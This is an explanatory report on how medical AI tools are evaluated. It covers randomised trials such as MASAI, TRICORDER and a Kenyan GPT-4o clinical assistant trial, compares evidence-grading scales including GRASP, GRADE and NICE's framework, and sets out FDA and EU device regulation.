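More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become invasive. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, which could be due to chance. The paper had no data on interval cancers. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) names MASAI and PRAIM as notable examples of high-level evidence, which few authorised products have.

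### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

The TRICORDER trial tested a stethoscope that records heart sounds and a 15-second heart tracing, and uses three algorithms to look for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and valve disease. All three algorithms had regulatory approval. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 British general practices with 1.55 million patients. After 12 months, the practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that they did no better on atrial fibrillation.

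StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, recounts that British media had reported much better results from the same trial months earlier. In August 2025, they said that the stethoscope doubled the detection of heart failure. The researchers had compared patients examined with the device with similar patients at control practices, and found 2.33 times as many diagnoses among the examined patients. They could link records for only about half of the examined patients. Lumley points out that randomisation no longer protects this comparison, because it depends on how well the researchers matched the two groups. A reader's comment on the post adds that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease.

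Both results could in principle be right. Doctors used the device for only 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 patients, so even a large benefit for those examined would barely affect the total. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes one of the researchers as saying that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and did not connect well with the record system.

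But low use probably can't explain the whole gap. The upper end of the confidence interval for the randomised comparison is a 2% rise in diagnoses. If an examination really multiplied detection by 2.33, a rise of at most 2% means that the examined patients would have accounted for no more than about 1.5% of diagnoses without the device (1.5% × 1.33 = 2%). They were up to 1.8% of all patients, and doctors mostly listen to the hearts of people they have some reason to worry about, so the examined patients' share of diagnoses should have been well above 1.8%. Chance could explain some of this, but part of the 2.33 probably came from which patients were examined.

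### A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial of AI Consult, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The assistant read the notes as a clinician typed them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Kenya's device regulator had decided the product was outside its remit, so the trial was a stricter check than the law required.

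The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The effect could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

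Independent physicians rated the notes written with the assistant as clearly better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same clinic network also found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with a nearly identical tool. Better decisions may have been too few to show up in a 2% failure rate. But clinicians could also copy the assistant's suggestions into their notes, so a better note does not prove the patient got better care.

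In the trial, the assistant lost some of its potential effect because clinicians often did not fully follow its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed it in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts judged the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) still describes the effects of such tools on patient outcomes as uncertain.

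### Why trials seldom measure deaths

The number of patients a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is and how much the tool is likely to change it. If p₁ is the rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it, the usual approximation is:

Patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. To detect a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%:

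7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0819) / 0.0001 ≈ 13,500 patients per group

Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the trial. A fall from 10% to 9.5% would take about 55,000 patients per group.

Cluster trials need more patients, since patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes and so provide less independent information. Researchers multiply the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a cluster. With 100 patients per clinician and a ρ of just 0.005, the factor is about 1.5, which raises the 13,500 to about 20,000.

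The Kenyan trial's planners used that factor of 1.5 and assumed that the assistant would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would have taken about 16,000 patients per group, more than three times as many as the trial had. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting an effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Even MASAI was far too small to confirm the difference in interval cancers between its groups. Confirming it would take nearly 590,000 women per group.

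By contrast, a Thai trial of a sepsis alert needed only 574 patients to show that more of them got antibiotics within an hour (68% against 60%). Researchers choose outcomes like this because they can be tested in smaller trials. Speed of treatment and number of diagnoses are surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the outcomes patients care about, such as survival. A surrogate is useful if improving it reliably improves the real outcome, but often nobody has checked whether it does. Interval cancers are a better surrogate than detected cancers, because finding harmless tumours doesn't reduce them. However, *ESR Essentials*, a guide to measuring AI performance in imaging, notes that data on interval cancers can take years to collect.

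A hospital that wants to reduce radiologists' workload can measure it directly, as long as it also checks that patients do no worse.

Counts of successful trials tend to hide these distinctions. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, labels each one positive, neutral, mixed or negative. One positive trial found that an app with adaptive messages got people with diabetes and depression to walk more. In the nine studies that Taj and colleagues reviewed, care processes improved fairly consistently, but only four reported fewer deaths, and only one of those four was randomised.

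### Another hospital, or a later version

A positive trial shows that one version of a tool, used in a particular way by particular staff, helped the patients in the trial. Whether it would help elsewhere depends on the same chain of steps. The last step, treatment, usually works as well at other hospitals because antibiotics act against sepsis in much the same way everywhere, but the earlier steps may not. A hospital can check the tool's accuracy in a silent run, but it also needs to know who will receive the alerts and whether they have time to respond.

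MASAI took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, as an outside expert points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). Changing the setting can affect performance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software at 12 British sites, where the live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the cut-off needed recalibration. Results can also be better in a new setting. In a Nigerian trial described in *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, an AI stethoscope doubled detection of a pregnancy-related heart muscle disease. Routine care there probably missed more cases, and staff had a specific group of patients to examine.

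Software also changes faster than trials can test it. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021, and its interval-cancer results were published in 2026. It tested Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A maker can run a new version on the old mammograms and check that it flags the same cancers. If it does, and radiologists see the results in the same form, the trial is still good evidence. Trial results for a language model are harder to apply to a newer model, which may word its advice differently, and clinicians may follow that advice more or less often. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a benchmark for its time. PRAIM instead allowed ten software updates during the study, three of which altered the AI models. Its result is an average over several versions, which is arguably closer to what a hospital buys.

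### When weaker evidence is enough

Observational evidence can be enough if the effect is much larger than any plausible bias. If software lets one radiologist do a job that used to take two, a randomised trial isn't needed to show that reading time falls. But bias alone could easily produce an apparent reduction in deaths of one or two percentage points, so observational evidence isn't enough to establish an effect that small. Observational studies are also useful after a good trial. PRAIM alone would leave doubts about its adjustment, but together with MASAI it is good evidence that AI support also raises cancer detection with different software and in another country.

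Many people would match the study to the risk, with randomised trials for tools that could seriously harm patients and lighter studies for the rest. There are far too many tools to test each one in a trial with 27,000 patients, and a trial of a program that measures bone age would use money and staff better spent on testing a sepsis alert. Jacob argues in *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts* that traditional evaluation can't keep pace with AI, and calls for flexible, fast-tracked assessment.

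However, a low-risk tool does not necessarily benefit patients. The AI stethoscope looked fairly safe, and a lighter study comparing patients examined with it to similar patients who were not would have made it appear to double detection. Health services might then have bought thousands of them. Computer-aided mammography also seemed harmless when American payers began to cover it. Makers would also have a reason to describe their tools as low-risk if that meant an easier study.

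Randomisation need not be expensive. TRICORDER collected its main outcome from existing health service records, and a hospital group introducing a tool in stages can choose the order at random. For a low-risk tool, it would often make more sense to save money with a simpler outcome and a shorter follow-up than by dropping random assignment.

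## Other scales of evidence, and why they rank the same tool differently

GRASP is one of many scales for sorting evidence about medical software, and a tool near the top of one scale can be in the middle of another. Suppose a company has built software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Researchers have tested it on stored scans from three outside hospitals, with good results each time. In one reader study, twelve radiologists found more bleeds with the software than without it. An economist's decision model predicts that the software would save money and slightly improve patients' health. No hospital has used the software on patients, and nobody has run a trial.

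Under GRASP, the three validations alone would earn this bleed detector a C1. The reader study and the cost model are evidence of potential effect, which raises the grade to B2.

### Six levels of efficacy in radiology

Fryback and Thornbury published their scale in 1991 to assess how much diagnostic imaging contributes to patients' care. Its levels follow the steps by which a scan can do good: the image has to be technically sound and the reading accurate, the reading has to change the diagnosis, the diagnosis has to change the treatment, and the patient has to do better at an acceptable cost. Van Leeuwen and colleagues adapted the scale to AI for a 2021 survey of commercial radiology products, and split level 1 in two.

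| Level | What a paper at this level examines | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1t | Whether the software works technically | Reproducibility, error rate |
| 1c | Whether its output could be clinically useful | Correlation with other methods, potential predictive value |
| 2 | Accuracy of the software on its own | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC |
| 3 | What it adds to the diagnosis | Radiologists' performance with and without it |
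| 4 | Its effect on decisions about care | Changes in treatment or follow-up examinations |
| 5 | Its effect on patients | Survival, illness, quality of life |
| 6 | Its effect on society | Costs and quality-adjusted life years |

The split is useful because much radiology software measures things. A program might give the same volume for a brain region every time it analyses the same scan, which is evidence at level 1t. A study of whether that volume is related to dementia would be at level 1c.

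The bleed detector has evidence at levels 2, 3 and 6, but none at levels 4 and 5. Van Leeuwen and colleagues classify papers, and one paper can count at several levels, so they don't have to give a product a single rank. But anyone who sums up a product by its highest level would put the detector at the top, because a paper reaches level 6 by performing an economic analysis, even if it rests on guesses. The economist had to assume how often the detector changes treatment and how much patients gain, because nobody has measured either. The original order of the levels implies that a benefit to society depends on a benefit to patients, but sorting papers one at a time loses that connection.

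A study's level also doesn't depend on its result. A reader study in which the software made radiologists perform worse would still be level 3, because it examines what the software adds to the diagnosis.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues don't think every product should aim for the highest level of evidence. They argue that evidence of accuracy may be enough for software that takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, and that further studies may only drive up the price. They expect higher levels to matter more when a company wants health insurers to pay. Relying on accuracy alone seems reasonable for a tool that measures bone age, but it assumes that radiologists treat the software's measurement as they would their own.

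### GRADE and the certainty of each outcome

In GRADE, from which GRASP took its order of study designs, reviewers use all the evidence on one outcome to rate their certainty about the effect, rather than rating a tool or a single study. The rating is high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are at risk of bias, have inconsistent results, cover the wrong patients or outcomes, or are too small to give a precise estimate, or if other studies probably went unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large. Evidence from randomised trials can therefore end up with a lower rating than evidence from observational studies.

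One trial can also get several ratings, one for each outcome, whereas GRASP would give MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, a single code, A1. Reviewers would probably have high certainty from MASAI that AI saves radiologists' time. They would probably lower the rating on interval cancers for imprecision, because the result was compatible with a rise as well as a fall. They couldn't rate the evidence on deaths, because the trial didn't measure them.

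For the bleed detector, the three validations might support moderate or high certainty about sensitivity and specificity, depending on how well the researchers ran them. Certainty about disability or death would be very low at best, because GRADE's reviewers treat accuracy as only indirect evidence about patients' health. The cost model doesn't raise that certainty, because its results can't be more certain than the figures that went into it.

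### Readiness levels and phases borrowed from drug trials

NASA developed technology readiness levels to judge whether a component was mature enough to fly. On the nine-level scale, level 1 means that researchers have observed the basic principles, the middle levels mean that a prototype works in the laboratory and then in realistic conditions, and level 9 means that the finished system has worked on a real mission. Versions for medical AI generally use the low levels for building a model, the middle ones for validation, and level 9 for routine clinical use.

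The bleed detector would be at about readiness level 5 or 6. It could reach level 9 without another study of its accuracy or benefit, if enough hospitals bought it and it ran reliably. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was in use at hundreds of hospitals, so on most readings of the scale it was at level 9 when the Michigan study found that it missed most patients with sepsis. Readiness levels help engineers judge whether software will run on a hospital's systems, but they are a poor guide for doctors deciding whether to trust it.

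Drug trials have four phases. In phase 1, researchers check safety in a small group of people. In phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works and settle the dose, and in phase 3 they compare it with existing treatment in a large trial. Phase 4 covers studies after the drug is on sale. People who adapt these phases to AI often put tests on stored data in phase 1 and small studies with clinicians in phase 2, which would place the bleed detector in phase 2. But phase 1 of a drug trial starts when the first person takes the drug. No patient's care has yet depended on the detector, so under a literal reading it would still be preclinical, like a compound tested only in the laboratory.

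The comparison with drugs has some merit, since choosing a cut-off and finding a dose both trade benefit against harm. But a dose that works in one hospital usually works in the next, whereas no single cut-off suited all four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model. Drug phases are also normally mandatory, and calling a stage of AI testing "phase 2" doesn't make it so. A company can't normally sell a drug without phase 3 testing, but hospitals often use prediction models that nobody has tested outside the developers' own data.

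### NICE's framework and the evidence it requires

NICE's evidence standards framework starts from what a tool is for. NHS England commissioned it to show people who buy digital tools for the health service, and aren't experts in evaluation, what good evidence looks like. Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues (2021) report in *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies* that an initial search found eight existing frameworks that met at least some of NHS England's six requirements. None defined the evidence a tool must have. NICE wrote its own framework with the help of 13 workshops, attended by more than 150 people from 95 organisations.

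The first version sorted tools into ten functions, such as "inform", "calculate" and "diagnose", and grouped the functions into tiers by potential risk to the user. In the current version, from August 2022, NICE has three tiers:

- Tier A is for tools that save money or staff time and have no measurable effect on individual patients' health, such as software for managing non-clinical staff.
- Tier B is for messaging, health diaries and general health advice.
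- Tier C is for tools that inform or drive decisions about a patient's care, or that diagnose or treat a condition.

The bleed detector is in tier C, in the group for tools that diagnose, and its test results don't affect that placement. A higher tier means that a tool could do more harm and so needs more evidence. A reader who mistook the tier for a grade would think that the tool already had stronger evidence. The tier also doesn't distinguish much between medical AI tools, since tier C includes both a simple health calculator and software that reads stroke patients' scans.

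A tool's tier determines which of the 21 standards apply to it, though most apply to every tool. Some cover matters that no other scale here does, such as expected greenhouse gas emissions. Standard 14, on effectiveness, applies only to tier C, and its requirements depend on the tool's group. A tool that treats a condition needs at least one high-quality study of what happens when people use it, preferably a randomised trial, with a comparison that reflects current care in the health service. A tool that diagnoses also needs at least one high-quality study, but it can be a study of accuracy.

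NICE's examples of treatments include an app that listens for interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper. Oddly, the app would therefore need a study of its effect on users, while software that reads the brain scans of stroke patients might need only a study of accuracy. NICE softens this by warning that accuracy alone doesn't demonstrate clinical usefulness and may have to be linked to other research on what follows from a diagnosis. It also accepts less uncertainty where a quick, correct decision could prevent death or lasting disability, though it sets no figure for how much less.

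The detector's three validations might well satisfy standard 14 if at least one took place in a setting similar to British hospitals. The detector would still fail standard 15, which requires evidence from a successful pilot in the UK. Its cost model might not be enough either, because it estimates value for money, while standard 17 requires a budget impact analysis, which estimates what a particular buyer would spend and save. Value-for-money analysis comes under standard 18 and is compulsory only if the cost is substantial for the buyer's budget, so a small hospital could need more economic evidence than a large one for the same software.

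### Is NICE's framework too static?

Bahadori, Buckle and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Digital Health Technologies*, argue that the framework relies on predefined methods and can't accommodate software that keeps learning from new data. Their main example is KardiaMobile, a portable heart monitor with AI, which they say was hard to evaluate with traditional trial methods and to support with economic evidence that NICE would accept. They want NICE to assess tools in modules, with a first review based on preliminary data and regular updates as results come in from practice. They also propose a "sandbox" where developers could test and refine a tool in real clinics under supervision.

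The paper is a viewpoint with no new data, and part of its complaint fits the first version of the framework better than the current one. Unsworth and colleagues explain that NICE's original brief excluded algorithms that change continuously. But according to NICE's user guide, the revision extended the standards to adaptive algorithms, three years before the criticism. Under standard 16, the company and the buyer agree on how often the software will retrain, where the new data will come from, and how they will detect falling performance, including in particular groups of patients. In standard 15, NICE suggests a silent run on local data for AI tools. There is also a separate, earlier set of standards for tools whose evidence is still being gathered in use, which is close to the staged review that Bahadori and colleagues want.

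The objection still has some force. NICE says that a tool should be evaluated again if its purpose changes or if new functions move it to a different group. If the purpose stays the same but the model behind it changes completely, any new evaluation depends on the plan that the company and the buyer have negotiated. A large teaching hospital may negotiate a better plan than a small clinic, which may sign whatever the company offers.

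The 2022 text appeared three months before ChatGPT, and it also has a gap when applied to language models. Standard 5 counts it as a sign of quality if a company can name the datasets it used for training, with their source and version. A company that builds a medical assistant on somebody else's language model usually can't. The standard was sensible for an image reader trained on 50,000 labelled scans, but a buyer who applied it strictly would mark down nearly every language-model assistant for the same reason, and couldn't use it to tell which of them was better.

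Some proposed solutions look worse than the problem. Bahadori and colleagues suggest using machine learning to adjust the evidence standards in real time, based on live clinical data. But a company planning a two-year study needs to know which standard will apply when it ends, and a buyer can't easily compare two tools that had to meet different standards.

Others see the framework as a model to copy. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality*, a comment on Britain's national commission on regulating health AI, describes the system for regulating medical devices as static and NICE's standards as a strong foundation for matching evidence to the type of innovation.

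NICE has not kept to the timetable it set in 2022, when it expected to review the framework every year and planned the next update for after Britain's device regulator had put its reforms for software and AI into effect. NICE's *Digital health* page directs developers to the framework, but there appears to have been no revision since August 2022. A revision may be closer now. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). VODG's *Developing Evidence for Digital Technologies in Adult Social Care* (2026) reports that NICE and the health department are also to write an evidence standards framework for technology in social care.

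### Scales for agents and generative models

The July 2026 review *Agentic AI in medicine* sorted 557 studies of agents (language-model systems that carry out a task in several steps) into five levels of validation maturity:

1. Static benchmark: fixed questions or public datasets.
2. Agent benchmark: simulated environments where the system has to use tools or interact.
3. Retrospective real data: stored patient records or images.
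4. External evaluation: data from elsewhere, independent expert assessment or reader studies.
5. Prospective workflow: anything from silent running to clinical trials in a working hospital.

The levels show how close a test came to ordinary practice, not how much it proved. A silent run, in which clinicians don't see the tool's output, and a randomised trial with 10,000 patients both count as level 5, whereas GRASP would presumably put the first at C1 or C2 and the second at A1. Level 4 is just as broad, and can cover both three physicians marking an agent's answers and a test at six hospitals. These examples support the review's own caution that a higher level doesn't establish effectiveness or safety.

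The bleed detector isn't an agent, but its validations and reader study would place it at level 4.

The same review scores how elaborate each system is from 0 to 8, giving a point for each feature, such as planning, memory or tool use. Keeping this score separate from the evidence is a good idea, because a system with seven features and one benchmark result can easily look more mature than a simpler one that doctors have tried. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a review by an overlapping team, does something similar for models that simulate how a patient's condition will develop. It distinguishes four capabilities, from representing the patient's current state to helping a clinician plan treatment, and separately sets out what evidence would support each kind of claim.

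### The bleed detector on seven scales

The last column of the table adds two large, well-run randomised trials of the detector in hospitals. Patients did no better with it in either trial.

| Scale | What it sorts | The detector's place | Its place after the two trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | Tools, by their highest level of favourable evidence | B2 | B2 |
| Radiology efficacy levels | Papers, by the question they examine | Levels 2, 3 and 6 | Levels 2, 3, 5 and 6 |
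| GRADE | Certainty about each outcome | Moderate or high for accuracy, very low at best for patients' health | Probably high certainty of little or no benefit to patients' health |
| Technology readiness | Closeness to routine operation | Level 5 or 6 | Level 7 or higher |
| Drug-style phases | Stage of testing | Phase 2, or preclinical if taken literally | Phase 3 completed |
| NICE's tiers | Purpose and risk | Tier C | Tier C |
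| Maturity levels for agents | Closeness of the test to practice | Level 4 | Level 5 |

The detector moves up on three of the scales because of trials in which it failed to help anyone, and it gains a level on the radiology scale. Its GRASP grade stays the same, although the detailed report would mention the trials. GRADE is the only scheme in which a doctor can learn what the trials found from the rating itself.

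### Why the scales disagree

Scales disagree partly because some grade a tool on its best study and others on the whole body of evidence. Grading on the best study is quick, and it lets a tool with one excellent trial stand out from many weaker tools. But a company can then raise its product's rank with a single paper, and poor results in other studies won't lower it. Weighing all the evidence avoids this, but it takes much more reading and gives reviewers more to disagree about. GRASP is in between, because graders weigh all the evidence within a level but stop at the highest level where the verdict is favourable.

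NICE's framework differs from the others in a more basic way, because its tiers set the evidence a tool should have, while the other scales describe the evidence it already has. Neither kind of scale is much use alone. A B2 rating might be plenty for software that measures bone age but far too little for software that decides who gets a liver transplant. Knowing that a tool is in tier C doesn't help a buyer who hasn't checked the standards. A hospital could sensibly use NICE's standards to decide what evidence to ask for, and GRADE to judge the evidence it receives.

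Rankings also depend on whether a scale applies to the tool or to a claim about the tool. *Application of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence Evidence Standards* tried an earlier version of NICE's framework on apps for people with type 2 diabetes, and found that the same diet and exercise app could belong in one tier for healthy users and in a higher one for people with the disease. The paper lists this as an ambiguity, but the difference can also be seen as correct, since an app that gives bad advice can do more harm to someone with diabetes. The paper's stronger criticism is that the framework left phrases such as "high quality data" undefined.

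Fan and colleagues show why the claim matters for more advanced models. Suppose a model predicts how a brain tumour will grow. Researchers can test its forecasts by comparing them with later scans. If the company also says that the model can show which of two treatments would work better, accurate forecasts are not enough, and the same software needs evidence about cause and effect. Doctors may have given the stronger treatment to the fitter patients, so the model's predictions may reflect the patients' fitness rather than the treatment's effect.

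A single grade, such as B2 or level 6, covers three claims about the bleed detector that are not equally well supported. The company has good evidence that the software finds bleeds, some evidence that it helps radiologists find them, and none that patients recover better, which a cost model can't show.

A profile, which reports several aspects separately, can show this. Jacob's AI for IMPACTS framework sorts its criteria under seven headings covering integration into daily work, monitoring and governance, performance, users' trust and training, cost, technological safety, and the prospects for wider use. The detector would have some evidence on performance and cost and very little on the rest. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026), a paper on AI in general, uses two separate hierarchies of evidence, one for whether a system works internally as its designers intended and one for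 whether it is reliable where people use it.

*Agentic AI in medicine* proposes a profile with six dimensions: task performance, process reliability, traceable evidence, safety, clinical usefulness and external validation. Strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. The profile includes process reliability because an agent can reach the right diagnosis through a faulty process, for example by picking the wrong imaging tool and getting lucky. A test that marks only final answers would miss this, and the same mistake might harm the next patient.

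However, profiles take longer to read, and they may not give an obvious ranking of two tools with different strengths. Many participants in the GRASP experiment were in a hurry, and readers in a similar hurry will probably look for a single number even in a six-part profile. If there isn't one, they may make up their own by counting the good marks. A single grade is probably better for a doctor narrowing down a long list, but a claim-by-claim profile is worth the extra hour for a hospital about to spend a large sum on one product.

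## What regulators require before and after a tool is sold

A regulator starts from a tool's intended use, whereas a grader starts from the published studies. The intended use determines whether the software is a medical device, how risky it is, and which tests the maker has to run. In the United States, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), AI is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease, and the FDA doesn't typically regulate software for scheduling or billing. The same language model could therefore be part of a device when sold for diagnosing strokes but not when sold for writing invoices.

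### The three-part test for software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators agree on common methods, published a test for medical software in 2017. It has three parts:

- Valid clinical association: is the software's output linked to the condition it is meant to address?
- Analytical validation: does the software process its input correctly and give accurate, repeatable output?
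- Clinical validation: does the output achieve the intended purpose in the intended patients, in the context of their care?

For a calculator of ten-year heart risk, the first part is easy, because decades of research link smoking and blood pressure to heart disease. For the second, the maker has to show that the program applies its formula correctly and gives the same patient the same answer each time. For the third, the maker compares predictions with outcomes, to see whether about 12% of the people with a predicted risk of 12% develop the disease. The first part is much harder for software meant to detect heart failure from a patient's voice, because the maker has to show that heart failure changes the voice in a recognisable way.

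Despite its name, clinical validation usually doesn't require proof that patients benefit. The forum accepts measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, which makers can often calculate from existing records. A good external validation, which is phase C evidence under GRASP, can therefore satisfy the third part.

The FDA adopted the test as guidance in 2017 and withdrew that guidance on 7 January 2026, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports. When the FDA reissued its guidance on decision-support software three weeks later, it still listed the withdrawn document among its existing policies. The withdrawal probably makes little difference to what reviewers ask for, because the legal standards for authorisation stayed the same. European guidance on the clinical evaluation of software uses almost the same three parts.

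### Decision-support software that US law excludes

Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in December 2016. How much software is excluded depends on how the FDA interprets the four conditions described earlier. Critics of its 2022 interpretation, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions not in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued more lenient guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency didn't ask for public comment on the 6 January version, which is unusual for changes of this size.

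In its 2026 guidance, the FDA still holds that a program fails the condition about offering recommendations if it produces one specific output rather than a list of options. But the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events. The maker of such a program can sell it without clearance, but this depends partly on a policy that the FDA could reverse by issuing new guidance. Only Congress can change the exclusion itself, because it is law.

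Small differences in purpose or data can turn exempt software into a regulated device:

| Software the FDA would leave alone | Similar software it would regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
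| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |

The FDA regulates urgent uses because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. By this reasoning, a sepsis alert would presumably count as a device, although hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model without FDA authorisation. The exclusion also does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers.

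The FDA still recommends that makers of exempt software describe in plain language the data behind the program and the results of the studies that validated it, but nobody checks the description before sale. A maker that candidly reported disappointing results from one small validation study might meet this recommendation better than one that reported good results vaguely.

### 510(k) clearance, De Novo and premarket approval

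The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). Most class I devices need no review before sale. Class II devices usually go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale.

FDA reviewers first check that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. They then compare the technology and ask whether any differences raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. If the differences raise no such questions, the maker has to show with data that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A device that fails one of the earlier steps can't get clearance by this route, however good its results are.

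The new device is compared with an existing product, called the predicate, rather than with care that uses no software. If nobody has shown that the predicate helps patients, equivalence to it doesn't show that the new device does. The comparison of accuracy can also be unreliable. Suppose a new bleed detector has a sensitivity of 93% and its predicate had 90%. Unless the maker tested both on the same scans, the new detector may have scored higher only because the bleeds in its scans were larger and more obvious.

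The maker of a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate can ask for De Novo classification. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type with its own requirements, called special controls, and later products of that type can use the first one as a predicate. The amount of evidence varies widely. In February 2018, the FDA granted De Novo classification to Viz.ai's software for spotting blocked brain arteries. The company had tested it on 300 stored scans and shown that it could notify a specialist sooner than usual. Two months later, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Its maker had run a prospective study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, in which the software had a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 90%. A prospective study made sense because no doctor would be there to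 catch the software's mistakes. Neither company had to show that patients kept more of their movement or sight.

Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The maker can't rely on a predicate and has to provide valid scientific evidence that gives a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. This often means a clinical study, but the law doesn't always require a randomised trial. For diagnostic software, the study may measure accuracy.

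Even premarket approval doesn't guarantee that a tool will help in practice. In 1998 the FDA used this route to approve ImageChecker, the first commercial system for computer-aided mammography. Later studies found that this kind of software didn't help. In 2020 the FDA moved several kinds of detection software, including this one, to class II so that new products could use the 510(k) route.

### Pre-agreed change plans

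A significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new submission, which is awkward for a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks.

For example, the maker of a bleed detector might plan to retrain it on scans from a new brand of scanner. The plan could require a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 88% on a fixed set of test scans. If the new version reached 92% sensitivity but only 86% specificity, the maker couldn't release it under the plan, even though it found more bleeds than the plan required. The maker also couldn't use the plan to add a new purpose, such as detecting skull fractures.

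Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. GRASP leaves open how much a tool can change before the old evidence stops counting. The plans partly solve this problem, because the FDA and the maker settle the question for each product. But the public usually can't see the full plan or the test results for each update, so a hospital may not know how its current version compares with the one in the published studies.

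### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The bleed detector could plausibly be in either higher class, since a missed bleed can kill. Its maker might argue that it belongs in a lower class because it only reorders the radiologist's list and the radiologist still reads every scan.

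For class I, the maker declares that the product meets the rules and applies the CE mark itself. For higher classes, the maker hires a notified body, which audits its quality system and reviews the technical file for every class III product, but generally only for a sample of its class IIa and IIb products. Makers choose and pay their notified body, which gives that body some reason to be lenient, although national authorities supervise it and can withdraw its status.

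Every device needs a clinical evaluation, in which the maker collects and appraises the clinical data on safety, performance and benefit. The data can come from the maker's own studies, published research, or studies of an equivalent device. Makers of class III devices must run a clinical investigation, with exceptions such as some modified versions of their own products. The regulation's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so a maker can often argue that an accurate result is itself the benefit. If clinical data aren't appropriate for a product, the maker can justify relying on laboratory tests instead.

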